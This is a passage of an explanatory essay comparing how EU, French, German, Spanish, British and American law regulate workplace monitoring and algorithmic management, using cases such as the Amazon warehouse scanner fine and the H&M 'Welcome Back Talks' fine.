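An employer must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Systematic monitoring of workers will usually qualify. The employer has to describe the monitoring, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to reduce them. It should seek the views of workers or their representatives "where appropriate", and it must consult the regulator if a high risk remains. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so workers may never see how it justified the monitoring.

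The employer must tell workers what it collects and why, and a worker can ask for a copy of her own data, which the employer normally has a month to provide. She could use the copy to check whether the fourteen-minute gap in her scans coincided with a breakdown, and she can ask the employer to correct errors. Article 22 separately restricts decisions that software makes alone. The French regulator, CNIL, announced in August 2026 in *Décisions automatisées* that the Dutch regulator had fined Uber €824.99 million under these rules over automated decisions about its drivers.

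At each step the employer bears the burden of proof, because the GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply. In an American intrusion claim, by contrast, the worker has to prove that the employer went too far.

### Article 88 and national employment rules

The GDPR applies to shops, hospitals and social networks as well as to employers, so its principles are mostly not specific to work. Article 88 therefore lets member states adopt more specific rules for employees' data, by statute or through collective agreements. These rules must include measures that protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to monitoring systems at work.

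The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this power strictly. In a 2023 case about a provision from the German state of Hesse, which arose from a dispute over livestreaming lessons without teachers' consent, it held that a national provision does not count as more specific if it only repeats the GDPR's general conditions. In *K GmbH* (2024), which concerned a works council agreement on personnel software, it held that such agreements must also respect the GDPR's principles and its rules on lawful basis. An employer and a works council can therefore agree to add protections but not to lower the standard.

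States don't have to use Article 88, and national rules on monitoring vary widely. Greece prohibits employers from using webcams to monitor the performance of people who work from home, and Cyprus has a similar ban that also covers other invasive methods. Denmark allows companies to use workplace cameras for security and crime prevention but not to check how efficiently people work. According to Eurofound, only a few countries explicitly outlaw spyware and keystroke loggers. Elsewhere, whether an employer may log keystrokes depends on how a regulator or court applies the general principles.

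### The French fine on Amazon

The most closely argued dispute over these principles concerns warehouse scanners. At the end of 2023, CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. The company runs Amazon's large warehouses in France, where scanners record each item that workers store, pick or pack. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator began investigating after press reports and also received complaints from employees.

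The regulator objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans:

- "Stow Machine Gun" marked an error when a worker storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon considered that very fast scanning made mistakes more likely.
- "Idle time" marked periods of ten minutes or more in which the scanner recorded nothing.
- "Latency under ten minutes" marked interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

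Amazon relied on its legitimate interests. CNIL accepted that the company needed to follow the handling of goods closely and that its high performance targets could justify a scanner system. But Amazon already had many other real-time indicators of quality and safety, and CNIL considered these three excessive. One tracked workers' movements to the second, and the other two meant that workers might have to justify even a very short pause.

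The regulator also found that Amazon kept too much data. The company stored every worker's scans and indicators for 31 days and used them to reassign staff, plan shifts, assess performance each week and decide who needed training. The regulator reasoned that supervisors could use live data to help a struggling worker, and that weekly figures for each worker would be enough for assessment and planning. It found lesser violations too: Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers about the scanner data until April 2020, its notices about security cameras were incomplete, and several people shared one weak password for the video software.

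Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025 the court ruled that all three indicators were lawful but that keeping all of them for 31 days was not, and it cut the fine to €15 million. It held that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of supreme administrative courts, summarises the decision.

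PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons in more detail. The Stow Machine Gun indicator applied to only one of four main tasks and was used to find storage errors, so it did not force anyone to work faster. Idle time appeared only after ten minutes without a scan and did not govern legally required breaks. The court described the latency indicator more narrowly than the regulator had, as covering scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks. The court and the regulator therefore disagreed about what the system measured as well as how much intrusion the law allows.

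The court found that Amazon had been seriously negligent in how it stored the data, because it had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for each of its purposes. Amazon can correct this violation by deleting details sooner while continuing to record every gap of more than ten minutes, so the hypothetical warehouse worker's fourteen-minute gap would probably still appear on a French supervisor's screen.

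The case shows how uncertain a proportionality test can be. A specialist regulator and a senior court considered the same system under the same article and reached opposite conclusions about all three indicators. The court also declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, so courts in other member states can still judge similar indicators differently.

### The Hamburg fine on H&M

Data protection law has been more effective against an employer that collected information it had little reason to want. In October 2020 the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a subsidiary of the clothing retailer H&M about €35.3 million for monitoring several hundred employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, republished the commissioner's press release as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro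 for Data Protection Violations* (2020).

Since at least 2014, team leaders had held "Welcome Back Talks" with employees returning from holiday or sick leave. They often recorded the employees' holiday activities, symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors also gathered details about family problems and religious beliefs from casual conversations. The company stored these notes permanently on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read parts of them. Managers combined the notes with detailed evaluations of each person's work to build profiles, which they used in employment decisions.

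This monitoring required only a shared drive and managers who took notes. Article 9 of the GDPR also protects data about health and religion more strictly than other personal data. The commissioner found that combining private details with work records was a particularly serious intrusion on employees' rights.

In October 2019, a configuration error exposed the practice by making the notes visible across the company for several hours. The commissioner learned of it from press reports, ordered H&M to freeze the drive and obtained about 60 gigabytes of data. H&M apologised, appointed a data protection coordinator and agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation. The law led to a large fine and a remedy for the workers, but the practice had by then continued for at least five years without any assessment or access request stopping it.

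### California's consumer privacy statute

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the main American counterpart to the GDPR. Despite its name, it has fully covered employees, job applicants and contractors since 1 January 2023, when an exemption for employment data expired. Most other states' general privacy statutes exclude employees. The CCPA applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and either have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or trade in personal data on a large scale. It does not cover most small firms, charities or public employers.

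An employer covered by the Act must tell workers which categories of data it collects, why, and how long it will keep them. Workers can ask to see their data, correct errors, have some of it deleted and limit certain uses of sensitive data. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for not telling job applicants about these rights.

The CCPA also requires collection, use and retention to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the stated purpose, which resembles data minimisation under the GDPR. But a Californian employer does not need a lawful basis for monitoring, so it does not have to show that its interest in a pace score outweighs the worker's interest in being left alone.

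Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 add rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses already using this technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include hiring, assigning work, setting pay, promoting, demoting, suspending and dismissing people. Employers must explain the technology before using it, give workers access to information on how it was used in decisions about them and, with several exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if workers can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

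The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a person review the output along with other relevant information, if that person understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. The hypothetical warehouse employer might avoid them even without such a person, because the list of significant decisions does not include written warnings. The rules would be harder to avoid if the software also suspended or dismissed workers.

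A separate duty to assess risks applies more widely. An employer must carry out an assessment if it uses automated processing to infer someone's performance at work from systematic observation, even if a manager makes every decision. The warehouse's pace score would probably require one. Employers must complete the assessment before starting this kind of monitoring, but for monitoring that began before 2026 they have until 31 December 2027. They must submit their first reports on these assessments to the privacy agency by 1 April 2028.

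### Whether data protection can limit the pace of work

The main objection to this approach is that an employer can handle data lawfully and still demand an unreasonable amount of work. A warehouse might publish a clear privacy notice, delete its records promptly and give workers copies of their scans, while setting a target that leaves them exhausted or injured. Data protection law governs information about people, and a target of 100 scans an hour is not information about anyone. The French regulator gave Amazon one of the largest fines imposed on an employer in this field, but did not question the company's performance targets.

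Supporters can reply that limits on data also limit how closely an employer can enforce a target. A supervisor who sees only weekly averages cannot demand an explanation for each toilet break. Access rights can also give workers evidence for a claim under safety or dismissal law. The Conseil d'État considered working conditions when it decided whether Amazon's interests justified the indicators, so a worker could argue that a measurement system is unlawful because it makes the job unsafe.

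The reply is only partly convincing. The French court considered working conditions and still upheld all three indicators. An employer that has only weekly averages can still dismiss everyone whose average is too low. Data protection law can make a harsh target harder to enforce minute by minute and easier to challenge, but it does not establish what a reasonable target is.

Some legal scholars want to give employers fewer grounds for using data. In *Regulating AI at Work*, published in June 2026, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl set out eight options for legislators, including bans on some kinds of monitoring and on automated dismissal, fuller information for workers and their representatives, consultation rights, and a right to accurate decisions. Adams-Prassl argues that current data protection law deals poorly with collective harms, anonymous data, inaccurate processing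 and the inferences that employers draw from data.

The proposal on legal grounds would allow algorithmic management in only three situations: when it is intrinsically connected to the employment contract and strictly necessary for performing it, when it is necessary for complying with a legal obligation, or when it is necessary for protecting someone's vital interests. In each case, it would also have to achieve its goal in a proportionate way. Employers could no longer rely on consent, the public interest or their own legitimate interests.

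In the dispute over Amazon's scanners, Amazon won on the three indicators because the court accepted its legitimate interests. Under the proposal, it would have had to show that the employment contract could not work without those indicators. That would be difficult, because warehouses operated for decades without marking pauses of a few minutes. But an employer might write a scan target into the contract and then argue that it has to count scans to see whether workers meet it. The proposal's effect would depend largely on how strictly courts applied the words "intrinsically connected".

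The proposal could also restrict monitoring that many workers accept. Adams-Prassl defines algorithmic management to include collecting information to supervise workers' behaviour, which could cover software that detects theft or leaks. Employers usually justify such software by their legitimate interests. Some could instead rely on a legal duty, since the GDPR requires them to keep personal data secure, but that duty would not obviously cover monitoring to protect a shop's stock. A legislature could address this by keeping a narrow legal ground for security monitoring and forbidding employers to reuse the data to rate performance.

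Another option, which addresses the pace of work more directly, would have employers assess their algorithmic management systems every year, consult workers' representatives, and publish the results without confidential details. Unlike an assessment under the GDPR, this one would specifically cover pay, working time, accidents and psychological strain. Workers could then see whether their employer had found a target harmful, although the option as outlined would not itself oblige the employer to lower the target.

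### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission wants to change the GDPR in a different direction. In November 2025 it proposed a package called the "Digital Omnibus". *Tech / Data* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm DWF, describes the package as intended to simplify European digital regulation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the changes before they become law.

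Several of the proposals would affect workers. One would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present people do not have to give a reason for a request, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that they may request their data to prepare a legal claim. Employers could try to use the new wording against a dismissed worker who asks for her scan records to challenge the dismissal.

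Another proposal would state that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards and a balancing test. Adams-Prassl would remove this legal ground for algorithmic management. The Commission would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that the GDPR would not apply to information held by an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person concerned. An employer can usually identify its own staff, so this change would matter more for vendors that hold workers' records without their names. In a joint opinion on the package, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition (DWF, 2026).

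## The case for giving workers a collective say

Most rights in data protection law belong to individual workers, who have to use them against the employer that pays them and sets their targets. Supporters of collective bargaining object to this imbalance of power. They argue that an employer that can see every pause gains control over its whole workforce, and that workers can only counter this by acting together. They want unions or works councils to negotiate which tools an employer introduces, how it uses the results and when it must stop monitoring.

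### Why individual rights may not be enough

Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano agree in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that complying with the GDPR does not make an employer's targets reasonable. They support stronger individual rights, such as independent human review, but also want collective bargaining to cover how these systems are designed and introduced. They think workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before the employer installs it.

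In *The Law of Employee Data* (2022), the American law professor Matthew Bodie proposes that workers share in governing their data, rejecting the choice between treating it as private information and treating it as property. The warehouse example helps explain why. The employer might base its target of 100 scans an hour on the records of several hundred people. If one of them persuaded the employer to delete her data, the target would hardly change and would still apply to her.

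The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the moral argument in *Private Government* (2017). She uses "government" for any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. A government is private if it does not have to answer to the people it governs. By this definition most firms are private governments, because managers can set a target, watch whether workers meet it and dismiss those who don't, without giving workers any say.

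Anderson considers four ways to protect people from a government: letting them leave, making the government follow known rules, giving people fixed rights, and giving them a voice in decisions. All four can help at work, but Anderson argues that the first three cannot replace the fourth. In a reply in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen is less worried about employers' power because firms have to compete for workers. Cowen's point is weaker for monitoring than for many other working conditions, because large American employers monitor so widely that someone who leaves one warehouse over its scanners may well find similar ones at the next.

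Involving workers also makes practical sense because the same tool can be harmless in one workplace and oppressive in another. Workers can know details that a legislature cannot, such as how often a particular conveyor jams. These reasons don't settle how much say workers should have, and the law varies by country, from a right to information to a right to block the tool.

### Co-determination in Germany

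German works councils have one of the strongest collective rights over workplace monitoring. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives them co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has interpreted "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer's intentions don't matter. A company that buys software to manage its stock needs the council's agreement if the software also records which employee moved each item.

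The court has applied this test broadly. In 2018 it refused to exempt trivial tools in a case about an employer that recorded attendance in an Excel spreadsheet. In 2024 it held that the rule covered headsets that shop workers used to talk to one another, because managers could listen in, even though the system stored no recordings.

A council has no say over monitoring that a statute already requires, such as the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg also rejected a council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The employer could not see what staff typed, so it could not use the program to monitor them.

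If the right applies, the employer may not start using the tool until the council agrees. A council can ask a labour court to stop an employer that goes ahead anyway. This puts the council in a strong position to negotiate conditions. It might accept the warehouse scanners, for example, only if the employer reports pace by team, deletes individual scans after a week and never uses them for warnings. Many German agreements on software contain a general ban on using it to monitor individual performance.

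The right does not let a council block a tool forever. If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which works as follows:

1. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members and agree on an impartial chair, who is often a labour court judge. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one.
2. The board hears both sides and tries to find a compromise.
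3. If this fails, the members vote, at first without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too.
4. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement and binds both sides. Either can ask a labour court within two weeks to overturn it on the ground that the board went beyond its discretion.

The employer pays for all of this. Since the chair's vote can decide the outcome, neither side can count on winning, and both have a reason to settle earlier. The chair must weigh the interests of both the business and its employees, so a council that refuses all monitoring will probably lose.

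The council's right comes from the employer's use of the technology, not from the work target the employer sets. The council has separate rights over piece rates and some health measures, but no general right to decide how much work an employer may demand. It therefore influences the pace of work partly indirectly, by agreeing to the scanners only if the employer accepts conditions on how it uses their counts.

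### The duty to inform in Spain

Spain requires employers in every industry to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. The councils have no veto over these systems. A 2021 reform, best known for treating food delivery riders as employees, added the disclosure requirement to the Workers' Statute.

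For the warehouse, this would mean explaining how the software calculates the pace score and when a low score leads to a warning. The council would learn that the formula makes no allowance for a jammed conveyor. A separate provision lets the council issue a report before the employer introduces or changes a system for organising and controlling work. The employer does not have to follow the report.

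A union could still use the information to negotiate a collective agreement, support a worker who challenges her dismissal or complain to the labour inspectorate. But a council that receives a full explanation of a harmful formula cannot make the employer change it, though a German council often could. The duty also helps only workers who have representatives. *La IA entra en el contrato laboral* (Otero, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Spain's labour ministry was planning to make companies tell individual workers how algorithms affect them.

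### American labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most American private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a company could not fire seven non-union workers for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The same rule protects workers who protest together against a scan target. The employer doesn't have to answer them, however, and the rule generally doesn't protect a worker who complains only on her own behalf.

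The Act also prohibits employers from spying on union organising or giving workers the impression that they are being watched. A supervisor may notice what workers do openly in front of her, but a company may not go out of its way to watch or film them. This rule works best when surveillance has an obvious target. Software that logs every message and movement will also capture union activity, and workers may have trouble proving that anyone at the company looked at it.

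If workers choose a union, their employer must also bargain with it over pay, hours and other working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, held in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) that this duty covers the installation and use of hidden cameras. The employer must negotiate in good faith but does not have to reach an agreement. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can usually impose its last offer. The union may also have given up its right to bargain by accepting a contract that lets management introduce new technology.

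An employer that ignores its duty to bargain over monitoring may face only a weak remedy. The brewer Anheuser-Busch hid cameras in a break area without bargaining with its workers' union, then disciplined workers for what the cameras recorded. In *Brewers and Maltsters v. NLRB* (2005), a federal appeals court agreed that the company had broken the law. Two years later, the National Labor Relations Board declined to reverse the discipline.

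Strong unions can win limits on how employers monitor workers and use the data. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS restricts cameras that film drivers inside their vehicles. It also generally prevents the company from firing a driver solely because of GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. No federal statute gives delivery drivers these protections.

Employers without a union can't easily set up a works council instead. The National Labor Relations Act bans employers from dominating or supporting a labour organisation, and the NLRB has applied this to staff committees that management created to discuss working conditions. Congress included the ban to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. It also leaves most American workers with no lawful body through which to negotiate over monitoring unless they form a union.

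### The withdrawn NLRB memo

In October 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, tried to extend the law to monitoring that was not aimed at union activity. The general counsel decides which cases to bring before the Board and explains her priorities in memos to regional offices. Abruzzo's memo, GC 23-02, proposed a new test with three steps:

1. The Board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from acting with colleagues.
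2. The employer could answer by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, and that less harmful means would not meet it. The Board would then weigh that need against employees' rights.
3. If the employer's need outweighed those rights, it would still have to tell employees which technologies it used, why, and how it used the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

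The test resembles the European idea of proportionality, although it protects the freedom to organise rather than privacy. It could have covered the pace score, since workers who have to explain every gap between scans have little chance to talk to each other. But the Board never adopted the proposal, and a general counsel's memo does not bind employers or courts.

GC 23-02 is no longer in force, though accounts of its status conflict. The NLRB's *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* lists it by number and title among the withdrawn memos. William Cowen, the acting general counsel, issued the rescission on 14 February 2025 and gave an unsustainable backlog of cases as his main reason, according to *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda* (MacDonald and Carter, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act or the Board's past decisions, so the ban on spying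 and the duty to bargain remain.

### The British consultation

The British government came to office planning to require employers to negotiate with workers' representatives over the introduction of surveillance technology. Its position has since become less definite. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a government consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September, asked for views on three options and said that doing nothing was also possible.

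The first option is a statutory code of practice. A worker could not sue an employer just for ignoring the code. But if she won a claim for unfair dismissal or discrimination, a tribunal could increase her compensation by up to 25% if the employer had unreasonably failed to follow it. The UK government gives the example of a company that introduces keystroke logging without explaining it and later uses the results to dismiss someone. The government accepts that a code would not guarantee consultation.

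The second option is a legal duty on employers to consult and negotiate, "with a view to agreement", before introducing monitoring technology. They would negotiate with a union or, if there was none, with elected representatives. They would not have to reach agreement, but an employment tribunal would deal with those that skipped the process. Remedies might include payments to the workers they failed to consult. This option is the closest to the original plan, but it is much weaker than co-determination.

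The third option, guidance with no legal force, would be the quickest and cheapest, but it would probably do the least to change the behaviour of employers who already ignore good practice.

Some of the questions go further than the proposals, including whether employers should need agreement before using certain high-risk tools and whether they should have to suspend a tool until they have consulted properly. If the government accepted both ideas, the second option would come closer to the German system. Its definition of monitoring technology includes tools without AI, so the warehouse's simple pace score would count.

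The table shows what an employer would have to do before adding that score to its scanners.

| Country and workplace | Before introducing the score | If the workers' representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, with a works council | The employer must obtain the council's agreement. | It must wait for an agreement or a decision by the conciliation board. |
| Spain, with a works council | The employer must explain the rules behind the score and let the council report on the new system. | It can go ahead. |
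| United States, with a union | The employer must bargain, unless the union has given up that right. | It can usually go ahead once talks reach a deadlock. |
| United States, without a union | Labour law does not require the employer to consult anyone. | There are no representatives, but workers can protest together. |
| Great Britain, under the proposed duty | The employer would have to consult and negotiate. | It could go ahead, unless the final law required agreement for high-risk tools. |

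### The EU's Quality Jobs Act

EU law requires little collective involvement in workplace monitoring, except on digital platforms, which have their own directive. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) notes that the AI Act requires employers only to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. In December 2025 the Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management that would include rights to information and consultation. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, the Commission replied that it was committed to responding with a legislative act after consulting unions and employers.

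The European Commission plans to regulate algorithmic management through the Quality Jobs Act, a broader proposal that also covers health and safety, subcontracting, economic change and enforcement. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) said in July that the part on algorithmic management should make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from "excessive monitoring". That consultation ended on 28 September. EU law lets unions and employers' organisations negotiate their own agreement instead.

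On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by 5 December, when the summary of its *Future of Work in Europe* page mentioned no such proposal, so the content of the chapter on algorithmic management is still unknown. In late August, Angene (2026) wrote in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the proposal might take the form of a single directive or several measures.

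In its *Quality Jobs Act* (2025), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) calls for mandatory union involvement in decisions to deploy AI and a right for workers to challenge and overturn the systems' decisions. In a later statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, the ETUC complained that the Commission was considering too many non-binding measures. According to Pape, BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine existing bargaining.

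Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to require employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use, and to suspend it if it proves harmful. They also want it to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. Minimum rights like these would protect workers whose representatives are weak or absent, and leave unions free to negotiate for more. The Parliament and national governments will have to approve whatever the Commission proposes, and a directive would then need national laws to put it into effect.

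### Delay, cost and workplaces without unions

Employers object that negotiation is too slow for software. A company may try a monitoring tool on one team and then extend it to others, and the tool may gain new features every few months. The UK government warns that it may be unclear when the duty to consult arises, that repeated consultation could become unworkable, and that long talks could deter employers from adopting useful technology. This objection applies especially to the German rule, which covers almost any program that records who did what.

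Agreements and legislation can reduce the delay. German employers and councils can agree in advance how to handle routine updates, and return to negotiations only if the employer wants to use the data for something new. A legislature could apply the duty only to high-risk tools or set a time limit, and the British consultation includes questions about limits of one, three and six months. An urgent security update may need an exception, but an employer can usually wait a few months to introduce a score that will affect warnings and dismissals for years, while the workers it measures check whether it works.

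Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. A large company already has personnel staff and may negotiate with a union, but a business with twelve employees might have to organise an election before it could fit trackers to its vans. Supporters reply that early discussion saves money by preventing grievances and bad purchases. This is plausible, although the British consultation presents it as a possible benefit rather than a measured one. A lighter duty for small employers, such as explaining the tool and recording workers' comments, would answer much of this objection.

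Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that consulting workers preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This supports the case for consultation, but three firms are a small sample, and German managers and workers have long experience of negotiating with each other. The result may not carry over to a British shop or an American warehouse where neither side has that experience. The experiment also tested only consultation, so legislators cannot infer from it whether a right to block technology would have the same effect.

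The hardest objection to answer is that many workers have no collective representation. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so employers have no duty to bargain over monitoring with most of the people they monitor. In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to organise the election themselves, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. Platform workers often have no shared workplace, and many are not legally employees.

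The British proposal would partly solve this by having workers without a union elect representatives. Many workers would probably welcome it. ITPro's *Employee surveillance tech risks “spiralling out of control”, TUC warns* reports that 82% of workers in a poll for the Trades Union Congress supported a legal duty to consult before introducing monitoring, up from 75% in 2020. But newly elected representatives would have to question a vendor's claims about its software without a union's lawyers or experts, and would depend on their employer for their jobs. German law partly addresses this by protecting council members from dismissal and letting councils bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense.

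Even a well-organised works council can lose a dispute with an employer, and the resulting rules then bind every worker. In a 2017 German case, a conciliation board had approved a system at an insurance company that continuously recorded and compared the individual work steps of its claims handlers. The Federal Labour Court struck it down because measuring nearly everything employees did all day seriously violated their personality rights, and the company's interests did not justify it. The claims handlers had a works council, a negotiation and an impartial chair, but in the end a legal limit that the board could not waive protected them.

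## The case for banning practices and capping the pace of work

Some reformers want more legal limits like the one that protected the German claims handlers. They would ban certain monitoring even if a worker has signed a consent form or a union has accepted it, just as an employer may not pay less than the minimum wage to someone willing to take it. Others start from health and safety law and would let a warehouse keep its scanners but limit the pace of work it can enforce with them.

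### Privacy that workers cannot sell

Three US-based scholars, Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz (2017), make an influential version of the first argument in *Limitless Worker Surveillance*. They argue that privacy is a civil right and "not an economic good" that people may exchange for a job. Intrusion, they say, injures a person's dignity even if it has no other consequences, and it gives employers information they can use to discriminate.

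In the early twentieth century, Henry Ford sent investigators into his workers' homes to check on their private lives, but they could not watch every worker all the time. A phone app can now track a worker day and night at almost no cost. Ajunwa and colleagues argue that cost and technology used to limit monitoring, and that American law has not replaced those limits.

The first example is productivity apps. An executive in California alleged that her employer dismissed her for deleting an app called Xora from her company phone. According to her lawsuit, the app tracked her outside working hours, and her employer admitted using it to check how fast she drove when she was off duty. Other apps let colleagues monitor one another's progress. BetterWorks showed each employee's progress to the whole company as a tree that grew with accomplishments and shrivelled with poor productivity.

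The second example is workplace wellness programmes, which encourage employees to lose weight, stop smoking or exercise, often with the help of a fitness tracker. In 2013, 99% of American firms with at least 200 workers offered one, and about half of those firms paid people to take part. The Affordable Care Act let employers offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of a worker's health insurance, or 50% for giving up smoking. Flambeau, a manufacturer, normally paid about three-quarters of its employees' premiums. When one employee did not complete its medical tests and health questionnaire, the company cancelled his cover and left him to pay the full price.

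American disability law allows medical questions in a wellness programme only if the programme is voluntary, and it remains unclear how heavily an employer can penalise workers who refuse. A federal appeals court resolved the Flambeau case in 2017 without answering that question. The same year, in *AARP v. EEOC*, another federal court ruled that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had not justified its rule treating programmes with incentives of up to 30% as voluntary. The rule lapsed in 2019, and the commission withdrew a proposed replacement in February 2021.

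In both examples the worker appears to have agreed and often supplies the data herself. A ban would remove the pressure to agree. It would also protect people who refuse, because each worker who shares her data makes it harder for her colleagues to keep their privacy. If most of a firm's healthy employees share their test results for a discount, the employer can guess why the others don't.

Ajunwa and colleagues answer the freedom-of-contract objection by arguing that contract law does not enforce agreements made under undue influence. Few courts would stretch that doctrine to cover everyone who needs a job. Their comparison with the minimum wage and workplace safety rules is more convincing, but it doesn't settle which kinds of monitoring a legislature should regulate in the same way.

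### Three proposed statutes

Ajunwa and colleagues considered three possible federal laws, from broadest to narrowest. Congress has passed none of them, although California has adopted some of their elements.

| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave open | What has become law since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general privacy law | Protect all personal information, at work and elsewhere | Employers could obtain consent as a formality or describe almost any purpose as work-related. | California's consumer privacy statute has fully covered workers at larger businesses since 2023. |
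| An Employee Privacy Protection Act | Ban monitoring outside actual workplaces and work tasks, including off-duty tracking by apps, with no waiver by contract | Employers could still monitor work itself as closely as they liked. | No federal law. California legislators removed off-duty rules from AB 1331 before passing it. |
| An Employee Health Information Privacy Act | Extend medical privacy rules to health data from any programme or device connected with a job, ban its sale without the worker's permission, and let her have it destroyed when she leaves | It would cover only health data, and an employer could still ask for permission to sell it. | No federal law. California's privacy statute lets workers have some data deleted, and AB 1883 restricts emotion inference and neural data. |

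They considered the second proposal more promising than the first. Part of their case against a general law now looks weak, because they expected the law to rely on consent, and European regulators rarely accept workers' consent under the GDPR. Their other criticism has held up better, as the French ruling on Amazon's scanner indicators shows.

The second proposal would not have helped Amazon's workers either, because scanning goods in a warehouse is an actual work task. The principle that privacy is not for sale is strongest where the employer has little legitimate reason to look, such as at a worker's car on a Sunday or at her medical tests. It is less useful for deciding how closely an employer may measure the work it pays for.

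### The Stop Spying Bosses Act and NELP's agenda

Senators Bob Casey, Cory Booker and Brian Schatz introduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act in February 2023. It would have required employers to disclose what data they collected and how it affected their assessment of workers. It would also have banned them from collecting certain sensitive data, monitoring people off duty or using surveillance to interfere with union organising. The bill included rules on automated decision systems and would have created a division of the Department of Labor to regulate new monitoring technology. It expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

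In July 2025, the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American advocacy group for workers' rights, set out a wider programme in *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses critics' term "bossware" for both monitoring tools and the automated decision systems that use their data. It quotes a worker who told the White House in 2023 that software analysed footage from a compulsory webcam all day to detect violations that the employer had only partly disclosed.

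Tung and colleagues want legislators to regulate these tools directly, with additional protections when employers use them for discipline or pay. They also want to update older laws on safety, scheduling, pay and the right to organise, extend those laws to more workers, and strengthen unions. They consider strong worker organisations the best way to reduce the harm. In NELP's agenda, fixed limits are therefore a minimum that unions can build on.

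The two kinds of law are worth combining because a worker protected by a ban on off-duty tracking can still lose her job over a faulty score from her working hours. Tung and colleagues argue that monitoring worsens the old problem of arbitrary dismissal because software can rank workers continuously and flag those at the bottom.

### What state legislatures have considered

The most ambitious proposals have come from the states. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) reviews the 2025 state legislative sessions. The labour centre at the University of California, Berkeley, where Khan and Bernhardt work, has a policy guide covering more than 350 bills and laws on technology at work.

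The broadest monitoring bills, from California, Massachusetts and several other states, would have applied to employers of every size and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Many would have required employers to give detailed notice of monitoring, and banned them from monitoring people off duty or basing employment decisions solely on the data collected. Some would also have barred employers from profiling workers to predict their behaviour, or from using algorithms to set a different wage for each person.

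None of these bills became law in 2025. California's No Robo Bosses Act came closest, passing the legislature before Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 947, which restricts automated discipline and dismissal. Legislatures were more willing to stop AI from replacing people in particular occupations. Illinois, for example, protected mental health workers and community college teachers. Khan and Bernhardt report that technology companies have lobbied against AI regulation on an unprecedented scale.

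### California's bathroom law

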